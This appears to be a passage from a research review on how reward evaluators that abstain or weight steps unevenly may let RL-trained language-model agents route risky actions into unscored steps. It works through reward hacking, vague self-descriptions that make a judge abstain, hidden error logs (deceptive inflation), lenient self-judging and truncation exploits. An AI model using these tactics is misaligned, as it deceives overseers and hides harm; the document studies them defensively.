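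The instructions discourage the judge from abstaining. When deciding between "fail" and "not applicable", the judge should prefer "fail", and it must cite at least one step for every pass or fail. The judge returned "not applicable" for 1.9% of verdicts when it wrote new criteria for each task and its runs, compared with 10.7% when it used a fixed rubric. But these rules apply to criteria, so a step can still go uncited even when every criterion has a verdict.

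On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, DRACO raised the share of tasks completed from 69.4% to 85.3%. Training on the benchmark's own success tests gave 80.0%, and DRACO without dividing credit among steps gave 82.1%. Dividing credit therefore seems to add about 3 points when the judge writes new criteria, but it added only 0.8 points with a fixed rubric. One reason is that all steps get the same weight when all verdicts on a run agree, which happened in 76% of runs with the fixed rubric and 48% with new criteria. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs, or whether the judge cites the right steps.

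The policy may be able to affect the citations through its writing, because the judge reads the whole conversation, including the policy's account of its own actions. A comment such as "routine clean-up" could make a step look unremarkable. Each step is one block of code, and the policy decides how much work to put in each block. Splitting work across several blocks can increase its share of the credit, although padding a single block doesn't.

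Gandhi and colleagues also tested a cheaper version in which the policy judges its own runs. To check its accuracy, they had successive versions of the policy rejudge what the stronger judge had already judged. Over training, the share of the stronger judge's "fail" verdicts that the policy changed to "pass" rose from 22% to 35%. More lenient verdicts would change both the weights and the total reward.

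### Nine classes with fixed scores

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its judge assigns each step to one of nine classes instead of citing steps for each criterion. The researchers fixed the score for each class in advance.

| Class | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes a sub-goal | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option when the choice takes more than matching text | +0.10 |
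| Error correction | Reverses an earlier mistake | +0.05 |
| Neutral | On the right path, but fits no other class | 0 |
| Off path | A detour or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
| Missed correction | Carries on past a visible sign of trouble | −0.05 |
| Meaningless | Needlessly repeats an action | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | A mistake that a later step uses or that spoils the result | −0.15 |
| False claim | Reports an unfinished task as complete | −0.15 |

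The reward for a run adds twice the mean step score to a score for the whole run:

R = S + (2/N) · (s₁ + … + s_N),

where S is the score for the whole run, between 0 and 1, and N is the number of steps. GRPO then gives every step the same advantage. A neutral step differs from an unscored one in the weighted mean, because it still counts in N and pulls the average towards zero. Wan and colleagues add the step scores to supply detail that a pass or fail leaves out, and they use the mean so that a policy can't earn more simply by taking more steps.

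Two models trained on three groups of tasks with SeekJudge's rewards completed 29.8% of test tasks on average, compared with 26.5% when trained with rewards from the benchmark's own rules, a gap of almost three standard errors. For one model and one group of tasks, adding step scores to SeekJudge's continuous run score raised test success from 33.6% to 38.8%. A simple pass-or-fail reward from SeekJudge gave 35.9%, so the version with step scores beat it by only about 3 points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs.

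Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own advantage. Across the six combinations of model and tasks, test success changed by −10.0 to +10.3 points, with no consistent gain over the shared advantage. Inaccurate labels may be part of the problem. On a human-labelled test set of hard cases, SeekJudge's trained model found only 33% of the harmful steps, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were harmful.

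A policy can dilute the penalty for a wrong action by adding neutral steps. One wrong action lowers the reward by 0.06 in a five-step run, but by only 0.02 in a fifteen-step run, the longest allowed in training. The penalty also depends on how a wrong action is defined. Deleting files unrelated to the task does not spoil the result and no later step uses it, so the judge would probably call it off path instead of wrong, and the penalty would be a third as large.

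Part of the improvement during training was only apparent. For one of the two models, the pass rate rose by 13.7 points according to SeekJudge but by 9.5 according to the benchmark's rules on the same runs. The gap grew far more with CUAJudge, an existing judge that gives only a pass or fail, where the rises were 30.1 and 5.1 points. These figures cover whole runs, so they don't show whether bad behaviour moved into neutral or lightly penalised steps.

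### Weights from scores and positions

In Li, Wang and colleagues' *Step-GRPO*, a formula sets the weights for training on mathematics problems. A process reward model gives each step a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, and the formula adds a bonus for early steps:

Qᵢ = pᵢ + 1/√(i + 1), with i = 0 for the first step.

For each step i, every step j then gets a weight proportional to exp(QᵢQⱼ/T), where T is 0.3 in the training runs, and these weights add up to 1. The formula uses them to compute a weighted mean of the scores for each i, averages these means, and divides by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps and e is about 2.718. The division gives shorter solutions a higher reward.

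Li and colleagues want the reward to reflect the key steps and how steps depend on one another. They reject the minimum rule because it can put all the emphasis on a harmless detour. But their formula increases a step's weight with its score, so it plays down serious mistakes as well as such detours. For the four steps scored 1, 1, 1 and 0, the bad last step gets about 0.9% of the weight, and the weighted mean is 0.99 before the division for length. If the bad step comes first, it gets about 2%.

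Their stronger model solved 36.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, up from 28.7% for the model it started from, with answers less than a quarter as long. The reward also included correctness and format, so the weights can explain only part of the improvement. The policy can strongly influence these weights, because a step's score and weight both depend on how the process reward model interprets it. A well-phrased wrong step would receive a higher score and more weight, while an obviously bad step would receive so little weight that it barely affected the total.

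Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, put the emphasis on later steps instead. They want to allow the policy a "grace period" in which it can explore the problem and correct early missteps. Their method divides an answer to a reading or medical question into segments of equal length and treats each as a step. A step's score reflects how much the reasoning so far raises the probability of the rest of a reference solution, and the last step's score is the log-probability of the correct answer. The total is a weighted mean with weights from a rising sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1:

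wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−i)).

If i is the step number, the weights for four steps are 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. A single bad step then gives a total of 0.72 if it comes last and 0.79 if it comes first, so the weighting only modestly reduces the penalty for an early mistake.

On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, the full method reached an average accuracy of 70.7%. With equal weights it reached 68.0%, slightly below the 68.4% it reached without any process reward. This suggests that the weighting matters, but the researchers used a single random seed, and a difference of two or three points may not recur in other runs.

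The policy can't control where the segments begin, but it can move a passage to an earlier, lower-weight segment by writing more text after it. This would gain it little, because the weights differ only slightly and Zhong and colleagues use the process reward only when every correctly formatted attempt at a question fails. If any attempt succeeds, the outcome reward alone determines the update.

### Weights that depend on the evidence

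A step's weight can also reflect how reliable the evaluator's score is. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to mathematics problems with images, where a low score for a step may mean that the reasoning is wrong or that the policy or the evaluator misread the picture. In one of the paper's examples, a process reward model rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that was not in the image.

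Their method, EVPV, asks the policy to state the visual fact that each step relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or to state that there is none. A separate model extracts facts from the image, and the system gives each of the policy's M claims a support score pⱼ between 0 and 1. It combines these into one reliability score for the whole solution:

r = exp((1/M) · Σⱼ log(ε + pⱼ)),

where ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. This is roughly a geometric mean, so one false claim can lower it sharply. With three fully supported claims and one with a support of 0.01, r is about 0.32, whereas an ordinary mean would be 0.75.

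A *reliability gate* then turns r into a multiplier between 0 and 1:

α = 1/(1 + e^(−β(r − τ))),

where τ is the reliability at which the multiplier is one half and β sets how steeply it rises. The evaluator's step scores run from −1 to 1. EVPV multiplies the score by α if the step relies on a visual fact and leaves it unchanged otherwise. With α = 0.1, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.08 and a score of −0.8 becomes −0.08. In effect, the evaluator partly abstains, with a default value of 0. Because r covers the whole solution, one misread fact also weakens the scores of visual steps whose own premises are sound.

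The researchers tested the method on VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions with human labels on each step. Their evaluator with EVPV scored 67.5 on macro-F1, compared with 62.0 for an earlier process reward model. Macro-F1 measures how well an evaluator identifies both correct and incorrect steps. Adding EVPV to six general-purpose models raised their scores by 0.7 to 6.9 points. Those models also received the extracted facts as evidence, so the gate may account for only part of the improvement.

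This design gives the policy the most direct control over a weight, because the policy declares which steps depend on the image. Wang and colleagues checked how complete these declarations were, but they used EVPV only to score and rank finished solutions, not to train a policy. A policy in training could leave a declaration blank to keep full credit for a persuasive step with a false premise. It could also declare a false visual fact to reduce the penalty for faulty reasoning, though this would also reduce the credit for its good visual steps.

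## What can a policy gain from steps that are not scored?

A missing score doesn't by itself make a risky step worth taking. A policy gains by putting risk into unscored steps only under three conditions:

- The risky step earns something elsewhere, usually by raising the outcome reward.
- The policy can affect whether the evaluator abstains, for example through how it describes the step.
- The default value is higher than the score the step would get on average if the evaluator judged it.

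### A worked example

Suppose a risky step adds 0.4 to the expected outcome reward. When the judge scores the step, it catches the risk 90% of the time and subtracts 1. Sound steps, missed risks and unscored steps all get 0. If the judge abstains on a share a of these risky steps, taking one changes the expected reward by

V = 0.4 − 0.9 × (1 − a).

If the policy describes the step plainly, the judge abstains 10% of the time and V is 0.4 − 0.81 = −0.41, so training discourages the step. If the policy describes the same step more vaguely and the judge abstains 80% of the time, V is 0.4 − 0.18 = +0.22, so training reinforces it. V becomes positive when the judge abstains more than about 56% of the time.

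That break-even rate depends on how much the risky step adds and how often the judge catches the risks it scores. A step that adds only 0.1 would be worth taking only if the judge abstained more than 89% of the time. If the judge caught half of the risks it scored, the original step would be worth taking at any abstention rate above 20%. A step that adds more than 0.9 is worth taking even if the judge never abstains, but that problem comes from the size of the penalty, not from abstention.

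Vague wording can spread even while taking the risk still loses on average. At 40% abstention V is −0.14, a smaller loss than −0.41. Training therefore favours vaguer descriptions among the runs that take the risk, while also making the risk rarer. Routing develops if the policy finds a description that raises abstention above 56% before it stops taking the risky step altogether.

### Random abstention gives nothing to steer towards

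Now suppose the judge abstains on 80% of steps, chosen at random. V is again +0.22, so training still favours the risky step, though a larger penalty on the scored steps could change that. But vague descriptions don't make abstention more likely, so the policy has no reason to prefer them.

Random abstention also leaves the scored steps representative of the rest. If the judge scores 200 of 1,000 steps and flags 9, it has probably missed one among those 200, and about 50 of the 1,000 steps are risky. This estimate fails when abstention depends on wording, because most of the risky steps may be among the other 800.

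Many evaluators fall between these cases, from FaithMed, where only the policy's actions affect which criteria apply, to EVPV, where the policy declares which steps depend on the image.

### What an unscored step earns by default

In the worked example, a sound step earns 0 and a caught risk earns −1, so a default of zero is the best score available. With a default of −1, the vaguely worded step would have a value of −0.58 instead of +0.22. Many evaluators score from 0 to 1, where zero is a failing score.

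The next table uses invented numbers to compare four defaults on the 0-to-1 scale. The judge passes 10% of harmful steps and 95% of sound ones, so the expected score is 0.10 for a harmful step and 0.95 for a sound one. Scored steps average 0.7 across the training batch and 0.8 among the other steps of this run. The run succeeds and earns an outcome reward of 1.

| Treatment of the unscored step | Value it receives | Harmful step's gain from going unscored | Sound step's gain from going unscored |
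|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.10 | −0.95 |
| Average of all scored steps in the batch | 0.7 | +0.60 | −0.25 |
| Drop it and renormalise | 0.8 | +0.70 | −0.15 |
| Inherit the outcome reward | 1 | +0.90 | +0.05 |

Of the four defaults, only zero removes the policy's gain from hiding harm. But it also treats every sound step the judge can't assess as a failure, so the policy may learn to avoid whole kinds of useful work. Any default between 0.10 and 0.95 rewards the policy for getting its sound steps scored and its harmful ones skipped.

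Dropping an unscored step in effect gives it the average score of the run's other steps, so a policy can raise the step's value by adding easy steps that score well. Giving the step the batch average is harder to exploit, because a single run has little effect on that average. Giving it the run's outcome reward is worse, because a risky step that helps the run succeed is then rewarded twice, once through the outcome reward and again through its own score. Developers can end up with something close to this unintentionally, since plain GRPO gives every token the advantage of the whole run.

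Group-relative training also means that a default of zero is rarely neutral. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, work this out for a related case, in which the policy itself fails to submit an answer to a mathematics problem. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and no answer 0. If the policy is right with probability p_R and wrong with probability p_W, the expected advantage of not answering is proportional to

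λ·p_W − p_R.

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0, abstaining scores above average whenever the share of submitted answers that are right is below λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 20% for λ = 0.25. On a hard problem, training therefore reinforces abstaining even when no attempt has succeeded. The same arithmetic applies to steps. If three comparable steps score −1 and a fourth gets a default of 0, the mean is −0.75, so the unscored step looks better than average even though the evaluator found nothing good about it.

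One response is to adjust the default reward to the difficulty of the question. *TIAR* (2026) does this for the policy's own "I don't know", on the grounds that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally hard. The same adjustment could backfire for an evaluator's abstentions, because a default that rises with difficulty would give more reward to steps that are hard to judge, and the policy can make its steps hard to judge.

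### When abstention deters manipulation

Abstention can also make cheating less attractive. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) study people or programs that alter how they look to a classifier to get a favourable decision, such as job applicants who embellish a CV. Each applicant has a true quality x between −2 and 2, and deserves acceptance if x is above zero. Appearing to have quality z lowers an applicant's utility by γ(z − x)², and acceptance raises it by 1, so no applicant will misrepresent their quality by more than K = 1/√γ.

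Without abstention, the classifier accepts anyone who appears to be at zero or above. With K = 1, all applicants between −1 and 0 then get accepted by cheating. If the classifier abstains on everyone who appears to be between −1 and 1, an unqualified applicant would have to pretend to be at 1 to be accepted. That is too far to be worthwhile, so none of them cheat. Qualified applicants between 0 and 1 do exaggerate, but they deserved acceptance anyway.

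This works because an applicant gets nothing from an abstention, just as from a rejection. In the worked example of the risky step, by contrast, the policy keeps its 0.4 and avoids the penalty when the judge abstains. Whether abstention deters or invites manipulation therefore depends largely on how the default payoff after an abstention compares with the payoff from being caught.

Even in this favourable setting, deterrence has limits. With K = 3 and a low penalty for abstaining, the classifier's best rule halves the number of unqualified applicants who cheat, but those who still cheat exaggerate so much more that the average amount of cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.625. For a language model, it is probably more realistic to assume that manipulation is easy, since the model can reword a comment with almost no effort.

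### Rewards that count even when nobody sees them

A default value is a guess about a step whose real value the evaluator doesn't know. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this situation. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning. The policy chooses an action in the current state, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state.

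The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which controls whether the policy observes the reward. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. For instance, the policy may be able to request monitoring for a small penalty. After each action the environment generates a reward rᵉ, but the policy receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved". The goal is still to maximise the total of environment and monitor rewards, including environment rewards the policy never observed.

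An unscored step differs from a step whose reward is zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who has been giving rewards and then leaves the room. The policy stops receiving feedback, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Good results also count when they are unscored. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor in which the policy must press a button, and take a penalty for doing so, to see what the coins are worth. The best policy collects the large coin without pressing the button, because the coin gives the same reward either way.

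When a judge abstains out of uncertainty, the step has a value that the judge couldn't determine, so ⊥ is the right description. Assigning a relevance weight of zero implies something stronger, that the step's value is zero. That may be true of tidying an empty folder, but it was false of deleting the only copy of the sales records. A step marked "not applicable" fits ⊥ if the rubric left out something that matters, and zero if it didn't.

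Parisi and colleagues use an example with three locations in a row, A, B and C, to show the danger of treating ⊥ as zero. Moving from B to A loses 10 and moving back earns 2. Moving from B to C and back earns 1 and loses 1. The best policy moves back and forth between B and C, for a total of 0 per round trip. A policy that treats ⊥ as zero can switch monitoring off on the way to A and on again on the way back. Its counted reward is then 2 per round trip, but its actual reward is −8.

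They then trained policies on a nine-cell grid with a goal worth 1, some penalty cells worth −10, and 0.2 subtracted for monitoring. They compared several ways of handling ⊥, and each led to the same policy in all 100 repetitions.

- With ⊥ set to zero, the policy walked through the penalty cells unmonitored and asked for monitoring only when it was about to collect the reward at the goal.
- When the algorithm skipped every update with an unobserved reward, the policy paid for monitoring everywhere. In a version where a button controlled the monitor, it moved at random whenever the monitor was off, because it had never learned anything about that condition.
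- When the algorithm filled the gaps with a learned estimate of each action's reward, the policy avoided the penalty cells and stopped asking for monitoring.

With the zero default, the policy showed good actions and hid bad ones, as expected from the table of defaults. It needed no concept of hiding to do this, and the result is the closest the formal literature comes to routing. But the grid had an explicit action for requesting monitoring, while a language model would have to discover which descriptions make a judge abstain.

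The learned estimate worked because the policy saw the true reward of each action at least some of the time. The proof that this method always finds the best policy requires that, and also requires that the monitor never report a wrong reward. The second condition fails whenever a judge scores a step incorrectly, and the first fails if the judge abstains on every step of a certain kind.

When a policy can never observe an action's reward, Kazemipour and colleagues assume the worst possible value once the policy has tried the action often enough. Suppose one path leads to gold and another to either treasure or a snake, and the policy can never find out which. Their algorithm chooses the gold, even if the treasure is there. This gives the best guaranteed result, but it also rules out good actions that nobody can check.

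A more selective approach lowers the estimate only where the situation is unfamiliar. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) trained 500 neural networks to predict the rewards of a simulated plant-watering robot and optimised the robot's policy against the most pessimistic predictions. A policy trained with a single network watered one type of unfamiliar plant about 4 times per episode. The cautious policies watered it about 0.8 times and still watered ordinary plants at least as often as before.

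### When the evaluator fills in the gaps

A human evaluator who sees only part of a run often gives a verdict anyway, based on a guess about the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what a policy learns from such verdicts. Let s be everything that happens in a run, G(s) its true total reward, and O(s) the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator forms a belief about which runs could have produced O(s) and values the run at the average over that belief:

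G_obs(s) = average of G(s′), with s′ drawn from the evaluator's belief given O(s).

Write J for a policy's average true reward and J_obs for its average apparent reward. Standard training on human comparisons pushes the policy towards a high J_obs. Each run also has an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true reward J are both lower, so it sacrifices real performance to make its good work visible. They prove that when O(s) depends only on what happened, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show at least one of these failures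 relative to a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package, while the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can redirect error messages so they never reach the log. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability p_hide to the possibility that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, and the remaining probability to the possibility that the assistant never tried.

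We can calculate the incentive using invented rewards of 2 for a successful installation, 0 for no attempt, −1 for a visible failure and −2 for a hidden failure. In this example, half of all attempts succeed, and a successful attempt produces the same log whether or not the policy hides its failures. With p_hide at 0.2, a log that doesn't mention CUDA has an estimated value of 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4.

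| What the assistant does | Average apparent reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 0.8 | 0 |
| Skips CUDA | −0.4 | 0 |

Leaving errors visible is the best policy, even though hiding them looks better. In this version, the policy gains from hiding errors whenever p_hide is below 0.5. Lang and colleagues derived the corresponding threshold for their own rewards, and in small simulations the trained policy stopped hiding errors exactly at that threshold.

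The evaluator's guess about a silent log acts as a default value, and a more suspicious evaluator guesses lower. But in the paper's second example, a successful installation leaves no message, so an evaluator that distrusts silence teaches the assistant to print long logs that nobody wants to read. A default of zero on a 0-to-1 scale might similarly teach a policy to pad its work with explanations so that a judge will score it.

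A better model of what the evaluator can see helps somewhat. In four test cases, training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view produced the best policy three times, while standard training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. Even with a better model, some feedback lacks the necessary information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much worse the hiding is. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simpler mistake, which is to train a reward model on whole runs when the human saw only part of them. Training it only on what the human saw avoids this.

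### Three explanations for a shift

If risky behaviour becomes more common in unscored steps during training, the incentive described so far is only one possible cause.

The shift may be *drift without pressure*. Training changes many habits at once, and some changes may bring more risk into unscored steps even though the policy gains nothing from the missing score. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's watering robot is an example. The monitored half of a room contained only ordinary plants, while the unmonitored half also contained cacti. Watering a cactus carried a penalty that training never revealed. The robot watered cacti about as often as plants because its reward estimate had generalised from plants to cacti. It gained nothing from the lack of monitoring, and it would have learned to avoid cacti if there had been any in the monitored half. A gold check would still have found every watered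 cactus in the unmonitored half, which looks like routing.

The second possibility is *selection by reward*. The policy sometimes takes a risky step in a form that the evaluator skips. Those runs get more reward, so each update makes them more common. The policy doesn't have to plan this, but it must already produce such steps occasionally.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with other language models as judges, some of which accept junk such as a lone "{" as a correct answer. For each kind of junk, they multiplied how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it and by the 256 responses in each training step. The product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of rewarded junk answers per step. In all 12 main runs in which the policy learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited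 the kind with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often was the first exploited in only 6 of those runs.

The policy wrote junk on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers had to add junk to the fine-tuning data first. Three control runs without this addition showed no exploitation. With it, exploitation appeared only on hard problems, where an accepted junk answer is often the only success in its group and so gets a large advantage. This suggests that routing is most dangerous on tasks where honest attempts usually fail and the policy already describes some risky steps vaguely. But Lyu and colleagues' judges scored whole answers and never abstained, so the experiment supports the selection mechanism, not routing itself.

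The third possibility is *deliberate concealment*, in which the policy has some representation of what the evaluator can judge and chooses its steps accordingly. Deceptive inflation doesn't require this. Lang and colleagues define deception as any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of another goal, and they distinguish this from work on intentional deception. A policy that has only learned that silent logs lead to higher reward can meet their definition.

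These explanations predict different experimental results. In the table below, "skipped steps" means steps on which the original judge would abstain, whether or not that judge was used during training.

| Experiment | Drift without pressure | Selection by reward | Deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train again with the same coverage but random abstention | Risk still moves into skipped steps | No shift towards skipped steps | No shift, if the policy knows that abstention is random |
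| Train again with a default below the expected score of a harmful step | Little change | The shift disappears | The shift disappears, if the policy knows the default |
| Tell the trained policy that the judge now skips a different kind of step, without further training | No change | No change until new updates | Risk moves to the new kind of step at once |

Timing could also help distinguish selection from drift. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the number of training steps before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved that number. If raising the starting rate of vaguely described risks made a shift into unscored steps come sooner, that would point to selection, because drift has no obvious reason to follow this pattern.

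Concealment is the hardest cause to establish. There is strong evidence of it when a policy writes in its reasoning that the judge won't score a deletion, but a policy can also act on this knowledge without writing it down. A policy that reacts immediately to a new description of the judge also suggests concealment, although it might have learned to follow cues about scoring in earlier training without any aim of hiding harm. The causes can also combine. Drift may produce the first few risky steps that the judge skips, and selection may then make them common, so a single comparison of the policy before and after training would not separate the two.

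## Does behaviour drift towards what the evaluator leaves unscored?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test directly whether behaviour drifts towards steps the evaluator leaves unscored. A direct test would train a policy against an evaluator that abstains on some steps or gives them little weight, then measure the risk in those steps with a gold-standard check.

Existing studies each have only some of these parts. In DRACO, steps that the judge never cited still earned credit, but Gandhi and colleagues did not measure whether the judge had cited the right ones. Work on reward hacking against rubrics tends to use judges that cannot abstain. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, the training judge must answer true or false on every criterion. Suitable evaluators do exist. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan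 and Shao, 2026) lists several methods that score individual steps and one for agents that weights its scores by confidence.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a partly similar case, "strategic abstention" in a model trained on legal reasoning, but there the policy abstains, not the evaluator. The paper proves that a non-committal policy is optimal if the reward depends only on surface features and carries no penalty for abstaining. On 84 held-out cases, the share of responses in the required format fell by 79 percentage points during training, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. The responses had grown until they filled the length limit, and without the required format the true reward could no longer give the policy any feedback. The policy did therefore end up where the better feedback couldn't reach it, although what was missing was a usable answer rather than a risky step.

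The most informative evidence concerns responses that run too long to grade and qualities that a rubric leaves out.

### Responses too long to grade

Developers limit how long a response can be during training. A response that reaches the limit before giving its final answer is *truncated*, and a checker that looks only at final answers can't grade it. Developers can give it a reward of 0, like a wrong answer, or mask it because the policy might have got the answer right with more room. Masking means abstaining on the whole response, and the policy can cause this by writing more.

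He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tried both. In the main run for their mathematics model, which has 7 billion parameters, the limit was about 8,000 tokens (8K) and cut off about 40% of responses at the start. Truncated responses earned 0. Overall accuracy rose from the outset, but accuracy on the finished responses fell sharply over the first 100 training steps and then recovered slightly. The early gain came mainly from finishing more often. On any one problem,

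overall accuracy = (share of responses finished) × (accuracy of finished responses),

so a policy can increase its reward through either factor.

He and colleagues wanted training to improve the second factor, so they experimented with masking. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, with 16 responses per problem and the same 8K limit, under three different rules:

- Truncated responses earn 0 and take part in the update like any wrong answer.
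- Truncated responses count as 0 in the group's mean and standard deviation, but the algorithm masks them.
- The algorithm masks truncated responses and also leaves them out of the mean and standard deviation.

Without masking of truncated responses, overall training accuracy rose and truncation fell. When the algorithm left truncated responses out altogether, accuracy on finished responses kept rising, as intended, but overall accuracy fell and truncation rose steadily. He et al. write that this appears to be a form of reward hacking. Masking truncated responses but still counting them in the mean gave results in between.

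A developer who looked only at graded responses would have missed the problem. Suppose the policy at first finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, and later finishes 40% and gets 65% of those right. Accuracy on graded responses rises from 50% to 65%, but overall accuracy falls from 30% to 26%. In selective classification terms, both coverage and selective risk (the error rate on graded responses) fall.

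### What masking does to a group of eight

A small example shows why the rules have such different effects. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem, of which two are correct, two are wrong and four are truncated. GRPO then produces these advantages:

| Treatment of truncated responses | Each correct response | Each wrong response | Each truncated response | Sum over the four finished responses |
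|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0, no mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +2.31 |
| Masked, but counted in the mean | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | +2.31 |
| Masked and left out of the mean | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Including the truncated responses lowers the mean to 0.25. The finished responses then have a total advantage of about 2.3, so the update favours finishing as well as being right. When the algorithm leaves the truncated responses out, the mean is 0.5 and the finished responses' advantages sum to zero, so the update does not favour finishing.

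This explains why truncation might stop falling, but not why it would grow. It may grow partly because training makes wrong answers less likely, and some of that probability moves to responses that never finish. Suppose the policy is right 10% of the time on a hard problem, wrong 40% of the time and truncated 50% of the time. If the algorithm leaves out truncated responses, correct answers have an advantage of +2 and wrong ones −0.5. In a simplified model where the policy just chooses among these three outcomes, one update could change the shares to about 13%, 34% and 53%. Accuracy on finished responses would rise from 20% to 27%, but truncation would also grow, even though no truncated response was rewarded. On easier problems, where correct answers outnumber wrong ones, truncation shrinks under the same calculation.

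He and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the fall in overall accuracy. That would also require the policy to start running over the limit on problems it used to finish correctly. This could happen if longer reasoning produces better answers, because training would then favour longer responses in general and more of them would reach the limit.

A natural gold check for truncation is to give the policy more room. He and colleagues tested all three resulting models on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32K tokens, where truncation is rare, and found the same accuracy for each. The extra length had not concealed worse reasoning, but masking had not improved the reasoning either. They suggest that growing truncation may have left too few responses to learn from. Their final recipe uses no mask. Penalising truncated responses at 8K did no lasting damage, even though some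 of those responses would have been correct. The average response shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, and accuracy at 32K remained comparable to the original model's.

This is probably the clearest case of training moving a policy towards responses its evaluator doesn't score. But the change was in length, which is not dangerous in itself, and selection by reward is enough to explain it.

Truncation is also unusually easy for a policy to find, since 40% of responses in the main run were truncated at the start of training. A phrase that makes a judge abstain might be much rarer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit biases less closely tied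 to the task.

### When masking helps

Masking truncated responses has worked better in other training runs. For another 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, an 8K limit cut off about 30% of responses at first, and masking them clearly improved results. The benefit was smaller at 16K and almost disappeared at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking scored 1.2 to 2.9 points higher on four mathematics and coding benchmarks, apparently because the penalty for truncated responses had taught it to be concise.

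This makes sense if responses tend to be truncated for different reasons at each limit. At 8K, many truncated responses are sound reasoning that ran out of room, so a score of 0 is often wrong. At longer limits, more of them are repetitive text that would never have reached an answer, so a score of 0 is usually fair. In experiments with Qwen3-8B models, masking at a 20K limit led to longer responses than training without masking, but masking at 8K led to shorter ones. Masking also reduced the share of truncated responses that were stuck in repetition. He and colleagues' result therefore does not always hold at 8K.

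In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train models to write code and mask only some of the responses that reach the length limit. A response qualifies for masking only if it has not given a wrong answer and does not end in repetition (its last 128 tokens must differ from the 128 before them). The algorithm then masks a random share of the qualifying responses.

More masking made responses lengthen faster and settle closer to the length limit. When everything was masked, performance rose quickly at first and then declined. Masking a smaller share made progress slower, but performance peaked higher and training was more stable. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 38.7% with the full method, compared with 36.3% for both standard GRPO and a common variant of it. The full method also changes how the researchers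 choose the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the policy's output, so masking may not account for all of the improvement.

Two of these findings complicate the group-of-eight explanation. Li and colleagues count truncated responses in the group's mean, which should favour finishing, but their responses still grew towards the limit. They used Qwen3 models, which tend to write more as training goes on anyway, and masking weakens the penalty that would limit this growth. They also found that masking 30% of qualifying responses made length grow about as fast as masking all of them. In the group of eight, masking 30% would leave a truncated response with 70% of its penalty on average, an advantage of −0.40 instead of −0.58, while masking all of them would remove the penalty entirely. The size of an incentive may therefore be a poor guide to how fast behaviour shifts.

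### Runs that crash before grading

Agents that use tools can also end up with no grade because something breaks. In an audit of early training runs for a coding agent, *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that roughly 16% of runs had at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works, rather than by the policy. Timeouts alone spoiled 6% to 7% of all runs before the developers fixed the underlying problems, and less than 1% afterwards.

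A grader can also abstain by accident, when it fails to return a verdict. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes fixes for 11 training environments whose language-model graders had problems such as timeouts, oversized inputs, or replies with no verdict. The paper warns that if an environment reports such a failure as a score of 0, training treats the 0 as a real result.

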